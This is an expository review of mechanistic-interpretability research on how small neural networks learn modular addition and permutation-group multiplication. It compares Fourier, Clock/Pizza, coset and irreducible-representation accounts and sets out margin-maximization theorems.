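Once Nanda and colleagues knew which key frequencies the final network used, they could look for them earlier in training with two measures. The restricted loss keeps only these frequencies in the logits to measure how well the Fourier method works by itself. The excluded loss removes them and is calculated on the training pairs to measure how much the network still relies on memorization.

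For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorizes. The excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network can answer the training pairs without the key frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall, while ordinary training and test loss barely move. The network is learning the Fourier method and increasingly using it for the training pairs, but the memorized solution still interferes on new pairs. From 9,400 to about 14,000 passes, weight decay removes the memorized solution, and test loss drops suddenly.

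On this account, the sudden jump in accuracy comes at the end of a gradual process. Memorizing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than computing them from a few waves, so weight decay favours the waves once both methods fit the data. In line with this, the networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization, and less weight decay made grokking take longer. With enough training data, test accuracy no longer lagged behind training accuracy. However, the measures cannot predict when the jump will happen, and computing them requires knowing which frequencies the network will end up using.

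### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and found that networks can use the same circles in another way. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which weights both numbers equally. With constant attention, the neurons receive only the sum of the two embeddings, and attention can't multiply anything.

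The alternative, called the Pizza, uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. In general, pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer whichever side of the centre it is on.

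A ReLU network can approximately double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value, one handling positive inputs and the other negative ones.

The Pizza's weakness is that a midpoint can fall near the centre. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have the centre as their midpoint, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The Clock's logit is cos(w_k(a+b−c)), and the Pizza's is the same wave multiplied by |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre. For p = 59, the Pizza's logit shrinks to less than 3 percent of its full size when the two numbers are as nearly opposite as possible.

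Zhong and colleagues looked for this factor in two example networks. In the network with constant attention, they kept one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula. This network answered 32.8 percent of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4 percent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention reached 100 percent with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

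Networks that blended the two kinds of attention switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention grew. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch, perhaps because their neuron layers can do more of the computation. Some networks appeared to use different methods for different circles.

Many networks did not fit either description. Only 34.31 percent of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy passed the test for circular embeddings, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. The test is strict because it requires each of the first four principal components to be almost a pure wave. Even a network whose embeddings consist of Fourier waves fails if two frequencies of nearly equal strength mix within the components.

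These figures are still a reason to be careful with general claims about circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes two-dimensional circular embeddings as a robust regularity and cites Zhong and colleagues among seven studies that found them. It contrasts the circle with the prediction of neural collapse, a theory of classifiers in which p classes spread out over p − 1 dimensions. In that arrangement all classes are interchangeable, like the four corners of a tetrahedron, whereas addition gives the classes a cyclic order.

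### Approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a calculation modulo n into smaller ones when n is a product of numbers with no common factors. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, and the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the two cosets share only the number 10.

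A neuron can pick out cosets if its frequency shares a factor with n. When n = 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6.

A prime modulus has only approximate versions of these cosets. On the frequency-14 circle modulo 113, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours. A neuron of this frequency that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers 8 and 16 away, and McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. Each frequency produces a different run of candidates, and adding the logits across frequencies favours the number that all the runs share. An answer off by 16 is close to the correct one on the circles for frequencies 14, 35 and 42, but about 131 degrees away on the circle for frequency 52.

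They also prove that few frequencies suffice. To get a gap of at least δm between the correct logit and all others with probability at least ρ, it is enough to choose m frequencies at random, where

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound gives four frequencies, and for a modulus ten times as large it gives six. In the paper's experiments with prime and composite moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n. Solutions with one frequency exist, but they have poor margins and rarely appear.

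Networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer are an exception, because they learn nearly all n/2 frequencies. Adding a second hidden layer or trainable embeddings reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

Their evidence for frequency tuning comes from feedforward networks and transformers with one to four layers, trained under many settings. They fitted waves to the neurons. In the first layer, the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, both of the same frequency, almost always described a neuron's input well. Replacing the neurons with these fits left accuracy at 100 percent in most settings. In later layers of transformers, the fits also needed waves in a + b. At n = 66, frequencies that give exact cosets were more common than others in all architectures, as the comparison with the remainder theorem would suggest.

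The fits describe neurons only approximately. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) models ReLU networks with square waves as well as cosines, and proves that both kinds of idealized network reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows. A square wave has about 81 percent of its variance at its main frequency and the rest at odd multiples of that frequency, so a network can add correctly even when each neuron contains several irreps.

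The evidence for frequency tuning is stronger than the evidence for a universal algorithm. An approximate coset can be any run of neighbours on a circle, and any wave is positive on some such run, so almost every frequency-tuned neuron fits the definition. The concept covers both Clock and Pizza, which differ in how they combine a and b, because it does not specify that step.

### Disc or torus

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examine the inputs to all first-layer neurons of one frequency for every pair (a, b). If θ_a and θ_b are the two numbers' angles on the circle, each neuron's input is cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ determine which angles the neuron prefers for a and for b.

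If φ = ψ in every neuron, expanding the cosines leaves only two quantities, cos θ_a + cos θ_b and sin θ_a + sin θ_b. The points for all pairs (a, b) then lie in a plane and fill a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons depend on cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b separately. The points then form a torus in four dimensions, and the disc is the projection of this torus onto a plane.

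In a trained network, the phases φ and ψ can fall between equal and independent. If the differences φ − ψ are distributed symmetrically around zero, the share of variance outside the disc's plane is the average of sin²((φ − ψ)/2). When the phases are independent, this share is one half, and the variance is spread equally over four directions.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this equal spread, about 25 percent of the variance in each direction, in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side. Two directions held more than 99 percent of the variance in networks that add the embeddings, and in a Pizza and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock and Pizza networks share one geometry and that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

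The architecture of some of these networks determines the result. If a network adds the embeddings first, each neuron applies the same weights to both numbers, so its phases for the two must match. Only the networks with trainable attention could have produced a different result, so the disc in the Clock network is the informative finding.

The phases also affect how to read the logits. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) treats the sum over ReLU neurons as a numerical approximation to an integral. Suppose that the phases cover the circle evenly and that each neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(w_k c + φ + ψ), the form that McCracken and colleagues use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how training brings such phases into line. The average over neurons can then be worked out exactly:

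- With matched phases, it is (2/3π)·|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|·cos(w_k(a+b−c)), the Pizza formula.
- With independent phases, it is (4/3π²)·cos(w_k(a+b−c)), the Clock formula.

A plain layer of ReLU neurons can therefore produce Clock logits without using attention to multiply. This weakens the case for two algorithms, because Zhong and colleagues identified the Clock largely from its logits and their gradients. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues likewise argue that these measures mainly detect whether the phases match.

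Their own statistics don't rule out a difference, however. They trained hundreds of networks and compared the distributions of the pairs (a, b) to which neurons respond most, using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. Networks with constant and trainable attention were only 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the networks with side-by-side embeddings. But on gradient symmetry, one of the measures from Zhong and colleagues, they found a distance of 0.78 between the two kinds of attention, which they label a very strong difference. They also report that some first-layer neurons in networks with trainable attention contain a wave in a + b, which fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that two heads multiply.

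Both sides accept that neurons respond to particular frequencies, and the ablations support this. They disagree about how much of the combining of a and b happens in attention, before the neurons act. A plane containing 99 percent of the variance does not resolve this disagreement, because the remaining 1 percent could contain the products that make the logits independent of a − b. A direct test would remove that 1 percent from a network with trainable attention and check whether its logits begin to depend on a − b.

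## Permutation and other non-commutative groups: irreducible representations or cosets

Addition modulo a prime is a poor test of whether networks use irreps or cosets. A group with a prime number of elements has no subgroups except the identity and the whole group, so the only nontrivial cosets available are the approximate ones described by McCracken and colleagues. Groups in which the order of multiplication matters have more subgroups, and they also have irreps of more than one dimension. The best-studied example is S_5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Two research teams trained the same small network to multiply these permutations and reached opposite conclusions about how it does so.

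### What changes when order matters

S_5 has seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares add up to 120. The one-dimensional irreps are the trivial one and the sign, which is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. Ordinary numbers have the same product in either order, so these two irreps take the same value on ab and ba. The sign only narrows the answer down to 60 of the 120 permutations. A network therefore needs at least one of the larger irreps to get every product right.

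The larger irreps are matrices, which makes their features more complicated than a circle. A cosine and a sine are enough to specify a rotation of the plane, but a 4 by 4 matrix has sixteen entries. Each entry of ρ(a)ρ(b) is a sum of four products of entries from a row of ρ(a) and a column of ρ(b). A network that stores only some of the sixteen entries therefore cannot generally compute even one entry of the product matrix.

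One of the four-dimensional irreps comes from the 5 by 5 permutation matrices. As with the triangle of S_3, removing the direction in which all five coordinates are equal leaves an irrep, called the standard irrep. Multiplying each of its matrices by the sign of its permutation gives the other four-dimensional irrep, the sign-standard.

### Logits from traces

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks multiply group elements in three steps. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of an irrep. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab). The output weights score every candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character of abc⁻¹. No group element has a larger character than the identity, so the correct answer c = ab gets the highest score. It is the only answer with that score if the irrep gives each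 group element a different matrix. The method for modular addition is the special case of a cyclic group.

In the standard irrep, the trace of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4, and the ten answers that differ from it by a single swap have the next highest score, 2. On the same scale, one circle modulo 113 separates the correct answer from the next best by only about 0.003. A network that learns S_5 therefore has much less need to combine several irreps.

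To test the proposal, Chughtai and colleagues analyzed a network with 128 hidden neurons and separate embeddings for the left and right inputs. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, 16 for the standard irrep and one for the sign irrep. Of the neurons, 119 responded only to the standard irrep and seven only to the sign, while two never fired. A weighted sum of the characters of these two irreps explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. The researchers could also recover the standard irrep's matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden activations with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.

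They then removed or replaced parts of the network. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.8.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the neurons with exact entries of ρ(ab) | 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Remove ρ(ab) for the sign from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Remove ρ(ab) for the standard irrep from the neurons | 7.55 |

In the standard-irrep neurons, the term that matters, ρ(ab), makes up only about 11 percent of the variance. The separate terms ρ(a) and ρ(b) make up 77 percent, but removing them did not change the loss.

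Chughtai and colleagues also tested universality, the idea that different networks learn the same thing. They trained feedforward networks and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds each. The groups were two cyclic groups, two dihedral groups (the symmetries of regular polygons), S_5, S_6 and A_5 (the even permutations of five objects). In every case, a few irreps accounted for nearly all of the embeddings, and removing the ρ(ab) terms for those irreps ruined performance. They see this as support for weak universality, in which all networks use one family of features and methods.

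Their evidence goes against strong universality, the claim that every network learns the same features. Across 50 seeds on S_5, most networks learned two irreps, typically the sign and the standard, but some learned more. The sign-standard and the two five-dimensional irreps appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than feedforward networks, despite having more parameters.

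Dimension alone did not predict which irrep the networks learned. They learned the standard irrep more often than the sign-standard, which has the same dimension and separates the correct answer from the others better. In the sign-standard irrep, a single swap has trace −2 and no permutation except the identity has a trace above 1, so the gap between the identity's trace and the next highest is 3, compared with 2 in the standard irrep.

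### Sorting products by cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same architecture, training 128 networks on S_5 and 100 on S_6. They plotted the two inputs to individual neurons and found that each input took only a few distinct values. For example, one neuron had nearly the same value for all permutations in a coset of a 20-element subgroup.

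A worked example from their paper shows how a neuron can use such values. Suppose the permutations move objects between five places, and ab means applying b first. Let b move the object in place 5 to place j, and let a move the object in place i to place 1. Then ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. The 24 permutations that do this form a coset of S_4, the subgroup that leaves one place fixed.

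The neuron receives one number for each input:

| Place (i for a, j for b) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of a | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Contribution of b | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The total is 2(j − i), which is zero exactly when the product is in the coset. But the ReLU also outputs zero when the total is negative. The neuron fires for ten of the 25 combinations of i and j, all with the product outside the coset. When it is silent, the product could be inside or outside. A second neuron with all signs reversed fires for the other ten combinations where the product is outside. The two outputs sum to |2(j − i)|, which is zero only for products in the coset.

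There are 25 questions of the form "does the product move the object in place 5 to place 1?", one for each pair of starting and ending places, and the answers identify the permutation. When a neuron fires, its output weights rule out the permutations in its coset by lowering their logits.

To find out how common such neurons are, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S_5 and all 1,455 subgroups of S_6 for the one whose cosets best fit each neuron. They scored each fit by adding up the variance inside each coset and dividing by the neuron's total variance, so a score of zero means the neuron is constant on every coset. Over 99.2 percent of neurons scored below 1, and most of those scored below 10⁻⁶. The most common subgroups were those that fix one object, but many networks had neurons that matched different kinds of subgroup. In S_6, some neurons matched the cosets of unusual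 copies of S_5 that do not fix any of the six objects.

Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S_5 networks, and the other two were still 98 and 99 percent accurate. Stander and colleagues also altered the working neurons. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 percent. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, as expected if each neuron were half of an absolute value.

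They found no evidence that the networks look up or multiply irrep matrices, except for the one-dimensional sign representation. In their view, the weights concentrate on a few irreps because the weights are constant on cosets, and the logits resemble characters because the network counts the cosets that ab and c share.

### Five points in four dimensions

For the cosets of S_4, the irreducible-representation and coset accounts largely describe the same neurons. Subtracting the average of the five one-hot vectors from each of them gives vectors p_1 to p_5 in a four-dimensional space. Every pair forms an angle with cosine −1/4, so they are the corners of a regular simplex, the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. If a permutation g moves the object in place 5 to place j, it moves p_5 to p_j. The 24 permutations in S_4 leave p_5 fixed, so its orbit under the standard irrep has 120/24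 = 5 points, one for each coset.

A neuron that measures ρ(g)p_5 along a fixed direction computes a weighted sum of entries of ρ(g), so it is tuned to the standard irrep. It also takes a single value on each coset, because every permutation in a coset moves p_5 to the same point. The contribution of b in the worked example has this form. Its five values, −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, sum to zero, so they define a direction in the four-dimensional space. Adding 1 to every value would leave the neuron constant on each coset, but it would then also contain the trivial irrep.

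Counting shared cosets of S_4 also gives exactly the logits that Chughtai and colleagues propose, apart from a constant. The permutations ab and c share one of the 25 cosets for each place whose object they move to the same destination. The number of such places is the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves fixed, which is the trace of abc⁻¹ in the standard irrep plus 1. The close fit that Chughtai and colleagues found between logits and characters therefore cannot be evidence for irreps over cosets.

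Recovering ρ(ab) from the hidden activations has the same limitation. The answers to the 25 questions about places are the entries of the permutation matrix of ab, which contains ρ(ab) once its constant part is removed. A layer that identifies all 25 cosets therefore contains the matrix product, even if it compares two places instead of multiplying and adding entries. Comparison is enough because each entry in a product of permutation matrices is a sum with at most one nonzero term.

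The two accounts differ for other subgroups, since S_5 has far more subgroups than irreps. Stander and colleagues found neurons tuned to the cosets of D_10, the ten-element symmetry group of a pentagon. These neurons used one of the two five-dimensional irreps in some runs and the other in different runs, but they behaved identically. Labelling neurons by irrep would count them as two different circuits.

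Cosets do not explain why each neuron contained only one irrep, since a function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup usually contains several. Stander and colleagues say they have no explanation for this. That calls for an account of training, such as the convergence theorem by He and colleagues.

### How the neurons fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, combine the two accounts using what they call ρ-sets. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute, like the five corners of the simplex. They prove that a neuron's response to one input is both tuned to a single irrep and constant on the cosets of a subgroup exactly when the response is the component of a ρ-set point along a fixed direction and the subgroup leaves that point in place.

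A function that uses only one irrep need not be constant on cosets, and a function that is constant on cosets may use more than one irrep. The trace of the standard irrep uses only one irrep, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it is not constant on cosets. A function that is 1 on S_4 and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets but contains both the trivial and the standard irrep.

The earlier accounts described individual neurons well but said less about how they work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain in detail how ReLUs multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues did not specify which values the neurons should assign to the cosets, beyond requiring that the two contributions cancel for the right products. Wu and colleagues found that in many networks all the neurons of one irrep measure along the same direction, and that there is a neuron or group of neurons for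 every ordered pair of points in the ρ-set.

For the standard irrep, this means 25 pairs and five shared numbers s_1 to s_5, one for each place. The worked example is the neuron for places 5 and 1, with s = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). Adding up all 25 neurons, the logit of a candidate answer c depends only on the permutation g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹. Apart from a constant, it equals

−Σ_j max(0, s_g(j) − s_j),

where g(j) is the place to which g moves the object in place j. For the correct answer, g is the identity and every term is zero. For a wrong answer, g moves at least one object to a place with a higher number, provided that the five numbers are all different, so the logit is lower. Wu and colleagues call such a network bi-equivariant, because transforming either input changes the logits in a matching way.

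These logits only approximate traces, which are the same for all swaps. With the example's values of s, a wrong answer's logit drops by 2 if g swaps places 1 and 2, but by 8 if g swaps places 1 and 5. The trace of the standard irrep explains only about 53 percent of the variance in this circuit's logits. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed, it explains about 79 percent of the variance that the sign irrep leaves unexplained. That network's neurons may therefore not have shared a single direction, as Wu and colleagues found in some of their own networks.

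### Why some irreps are more common

The size of a ρ-set affects how many neurons an irrep needs. In the sign-standard irrep, an odd permutation also reverses every vector, so the ρ-set contains the five corners of the simplex and their five opposites. A full circuit needs a neuron for each ordered pair of points, so it takes 100 neurons for these ten points, compared with 25 for the five points of the standard irrep. Wu and colleagues think this is why networks prefer the standard irrep.

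For each irrep, the table compares this quantity with the gap in trace between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The gaps are comparable across irreps because the characters all have the same average size over the group.

| Irrep of S_5 | Gap | Points in smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a full circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Sign-standard | 3 | 10 | 100 |
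| 5-dimensional, first | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| 5-dimensional, second | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 6-dimensional | 5 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues list 12 points for the second five-dimensional irrep, but the stabilizer they give has 12 elements, which implies an orbit of 120/12 = 10 points.

They report that the order of these sizes matches how often Chughtai and colleagues saw each irrep. The match is good at the extremes. The standard irrep needs few neurons and is common, while the six-dimensional irrep, which never appeared, would need 400, far more than the 128 in the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely. The match is weaker in between. The first five-dimensional irrep needs only 36 neurons and has a wide gap, yet Chughtai and colleagues saw it about as rarely as the irreps that need 100.

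### What the compact proofs verify

Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to prove that networks give correct answers. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs is enough to establish its accuracy. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it describes regularities that make some of those checks unnecessary.

Their program receives a network's weights and a description of its ρ-sets. It builds an idealized network that follows the description exactly. Because the idealized network is bi-equivariant, its correct logit exceeds the next highest by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough to find that margin. The program then calculates, for each pair, how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized ones. If this distance is smaller than the margin, the real network must answer that pair correctly. The guarantee is weaker when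 the description is inaccurate, but it still holds.

For 100 networks trained on S_5, the mean guaranteed accuracy was 50.4 percent, and the true mean was 100 percent. About half of the networks got a guarantee near 100 percent, and the others got one near zero. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, not including the time needed to find the ρ-sets, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair.

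Many of the failures have an identifiable cause. In some networks, the neurons of an irrep do not share a single direction. These networks also have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training reached a poorer solution. Some networks have no neuron for certain pairs of points. One or both problems affected 45 of the 100 networks, and the mean guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7 percent. The affected networks still multiply permutations correctly, so the ρ-set account is incomplete for them.

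A similar program based on cosets alone gave no guarantee for any network. This is weaker evidence against cosets than it may appear, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. Their proofs cover only accuracy, and attempts to adapt them to the loss did not give useful bounds.

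They are more critical, with good reason, of the interventions by Stander and colleagues, which they repeated on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Exact cosets cannot be responsible there because 53 is prime, yet the pattern was the same. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, reversing both did no harm, and using absolute values reduced the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. A ReLU is half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and in a ρ-set circuit the first halves cancel when one adds up the neurons. Using the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, which makes correct answers more confident.

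In smaller irreps, the ρ-sets can be drawn. Wu and colleagues extracted a tetrahedron for S_4 and an icosahedron for A_5 from the weights of trained networks. The icosahedron has 12 vertices because five of the 60 elements of A_5 leave each vertex in place. The same two problems affected 48 percent of the S_4 networks and 78 percent of the A_5 networks, both higher rates than for S_5. Wu and colleagues observe that networks leave out more pairs when the ρ-sets are large relative to the group.

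### Dihedral groups

A dihedral group combines features of cyclic groups and permutation groups. It consists of the n rotations and n reflections of a regular polygon with n sides, and its irreps have one or two dimensions. In a two-dimensional irrep, a reflection has trace 0 and a rotation by angle θ has trace 2cos θ. For a polygon with 59 sides, the correct answer scores 2, and an answer that is wrong by the smallest rotation can score as much as 1.989. As in modular addition, the network can widen this gap by combining several irreps.

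*Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* (ICML 2026) concludes that both feedforward networks and transformers solve the task this way. The number of separate features they need grows only logarithmically. Individual neurons respond to cosets or approximate cosets. Exact cosets are of limited use when n is prime, because the only nontrivial proper subgroups are then the rotations, whose cosets each contain half the group, and the pairs consisting of the identity and one reflection, whose cosets each contain just two elements.

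The paper describes each cluster of similar neurons by a Cayley graph, whose points are group elements and whose lines join elements that differ by a chosen step. McCracken and colleagues use the same description for cyclic groups, where each graph is a circle like those in modular addition. In the dihedral case, each graph narrows the answer to a class of candidates, and the logits add up the results from all the graphs.

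The paper also takes steps towards proving a conjecture that networks divide and conquer every group multiplication task. This division need not be between irreps. In S_5, for example, a full circuit for the standard irrep can identify all 120 products by itself, dividing the work among neurons that each rule out one coset.

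## Which features maximize the margin

A network can multiply group elements correctly without concentrating on any irrep. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a network that memorizes modular addition. It has two neurons for each pair of numbers, which raise the logit of the right answer for that pair and cancel out for every other pair. The weights of these neurons contain all frequencies equally. Since such a network is possible, correctness alone can't explain why trained networks have circles. Levine asks more generally which algorithm training selects among the many that fit the data. For group tasks, Morwani and colleagues propose that training selects the one with the largest margin.

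### Why training favours a large margin

The margin on one example is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest wrong logit. A network's margin is its smallest margin over all examples. Larger weights make every margin larger, so a fair comparison fixes the overall size of the weights, measured by some norm. The margin at that fixed size is the normalized margin.

Once a network answers every training example correctly, larger weights still reduce the loss, because the loss on an example falls roughly exponentially with its margin. Regularization penalizes large weights, so the best weights under this tradeoff have the largest margin possible for their size. With a weak penalty, the weights grow large and the examples with the smallest margin account for nearly all of the remaining loss.

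*Regularization matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by s multiplies every logit by a fixed power of s. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the normalized margin of the weights that globally minimize the penalized loss approaches the largest possible value. Gradient descent may not find these weights. *Gradient descent maximizes the margin of homogeneous neural networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proves a related result for training without a penalty. If the loss becomes low enough, the direction of the weights approaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum of the margin, but this point need not be the global maximum.

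### From the whole network to one neuron

Morwani and colleagues study a network with one-hot inputs, one hidden layer and no biases. Each neuron has three lists of weights, u, v and w, and for inputs a and b it adds (u_a + v_b)²·w_c to the logit of answer c. Doubling a neuron's weights therefore multiplies its contribution by eight. They constrain the network's L_{2,3} norm, which means combining each neuron's weights into one vector, cubing its Euclidean length and requiring the sum of these cubes to be at most 1. A neuron's contribution and its share of this sum both grow with the cube of its size, so dividing the allowed total among several equally good neurons does not reduce their combined contribution.

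The margin is difficult to maximize directly because it depends on the worst example and the highest wrong logit, and both depend on all the neurons together. The proof replaces each of them with a weighted average. The average over examples is at least as large as the value for the worst example, and the average wrong logit is at most the highest one, so the averaged margin is an upper bound on the true margin. This bound is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so it is largest when every neuron is the best possible single neuron.

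The last step is to combine such neurons into a network that reaches the bound. This network must have the same margin on every example that carries weight, and every wrong answer that carries weight must tie for the highest wrong logit. If such a network exists, it has the maximum margin, and every other maximum-margin network also consists entirely of best single neurons.

For addition modulo an odd prime p, equal weights are enough. A neuron's average contribution is then

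2/((p − 1)p²) · Σ_{k≠0} û(k)·v̂(k)·ŵ(−k),

where û, v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier transforms of its weights. Each frequency is multiplied only by itself. If a frequency and its conjugate hold a share s of the neuron's squared size, they contribute at most in proportion to s^(3/2). One frequency with the full share gives 1, but two with half each give only about 0.71. The best neuron therefore uses a single frequency k:

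- u_a = λ cos(2πka/p + φ)
- v_b = λ cos(2πkb/p + ψ)
- w_c = λ cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ)

The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons and a dataset of all p² pairs. The maximum margin is √(2/27) / (√p·(p − 1)). Every network that reaches it has only single-frequency neurons, with at least one for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

A maximum-margin network needs every frequency because it gives all wrong answers to a question the same logit. The logits are therefore flat except for a spike at a + b. A spike contains every frequency, but each neuron supplies only one. Morwani and colleagues' construction uses eight neurons for each frequency k to produce cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), where c is the candidate answer. Adding these waves over all frequencies gives (p − 1)/2 for the correct answer and −1/2 for every other.

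*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of more than two numbers. The number of neurons that suffices grows quickly, reaching 2,944 for four numbers modulo 47. A network of that width again learned all the frequencies, and almost every neuron used just one.

### Conditions on larger groups

With equal weights, the same argument fails for the permutation groups. The best neuron in an irrep of dimension d contributes in proportion to (1 − χ̄/d)/√d, where χ̄ is the average of the irrep's character χ(abc⁻¹) over all wrong answers c. For S_3, this is 1.2 for the sign irrep and 0.85 for the triangle irrep, so all the best neurons would use the sign irrep, which can't identify the product.

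The remedy is to weight some errors more than others. If each of the three swaps gets a weight of 0.15 and each of the two 3-cycles gets 0.27, both irreps score 0.90, and neurons of both kinds can be part of the optimum. These weights must be positive, which leads to the main condition of the theorem for general groups. For every group element g except the identity, the sum of d^(3/2)·χ(g) over all nontrivial irreps must be negative. The theorem also assumes that all irreps are real, that the data include the complete multiplication table, and that the network has at least 2Σd³ neurons, again summing over nontrivial irreps. The maximum margin is then

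2 / (3√(3|G|) · Σd^(5/2)).

Each neuron uses a single irrep, and every nontrivial irrep appears. In the network that Morwani and colleagues construct, the logit for answer c is proportional to Σ d·χ(abc⁻¹). The sum is the character of the regular representation minus 1, so it equals |G| − 1 for the correct answer and −1 for all others.

The condition holds for S_3, S_4 and S_5, but only narrowly for S_5, where the sum for a 5-cycle is −0.30. It fails for A_5, where the sum for a product of two separate swaps is +0.79. The two three-dimensional irreps contribute −5.20 each to that sum, the four-dimensional one contributes nothing and the five-dimensional one contributes 11.18.

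For groups that fail the condition, Morwani and colleagues give equations for finding an optimum that uses only some of the irreps. For A_5, the solution has neurons for both three-dimensional irreps and the four-dimensional one, but none for the five-dimensional one. Its margin is about 3 percent larger than that of the regular-representation network.

Maximizing the margin doesn't always produce one irrep per neuron, as the theorem for sparse parity shows. The input is n bits, each +1 or −1, and the network must compute the product of k of them. The activation is the kth power, and the construction needs at least 2^(k−1) neurons. The maximum margin is k!·√(2(k+1)^(−(k+1))). For k = 2, one neuron computes (x_1 + x_2)² and supports the answer +1, while another computes (x_1 − x_2)² and supports −1. Their difference is 4x_1x_2. For any k, each neuron ignores the irrelevant bits and gives the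 k relevant ones weights of equal size. Each bit belongs to a different one-dimensional irrep of the group of bit flips, so the best neuron mixes k irreps equally. Whether neurons specialize in one irrep therefore depends on the task and on whether the inputs are one-hot, as well as on the symmetry.

### How closely trained networks match

Morwani and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71, using a small L_{2,3} penalty. Its normalized margin approached the predicted maximum, and nearly all of each neuron's power was at one frequency. All 35 frequencies appeared, each in a roughly equal number of neurons. Networks trained on S_3, S_4 and S_5 also approached the predicted margins, with each neuron in a single irrep and more neurons in the larger irreps. A network trained on the parity of four bits out of ten also had the predicted weights.

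These experiments closely follow the theorems' assumptions, so they test whether gradient descent can reach the optimum under favourable conditions. Reaching it required unusual training, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the loss falls. In the runs on modular addition, the researchers doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2.

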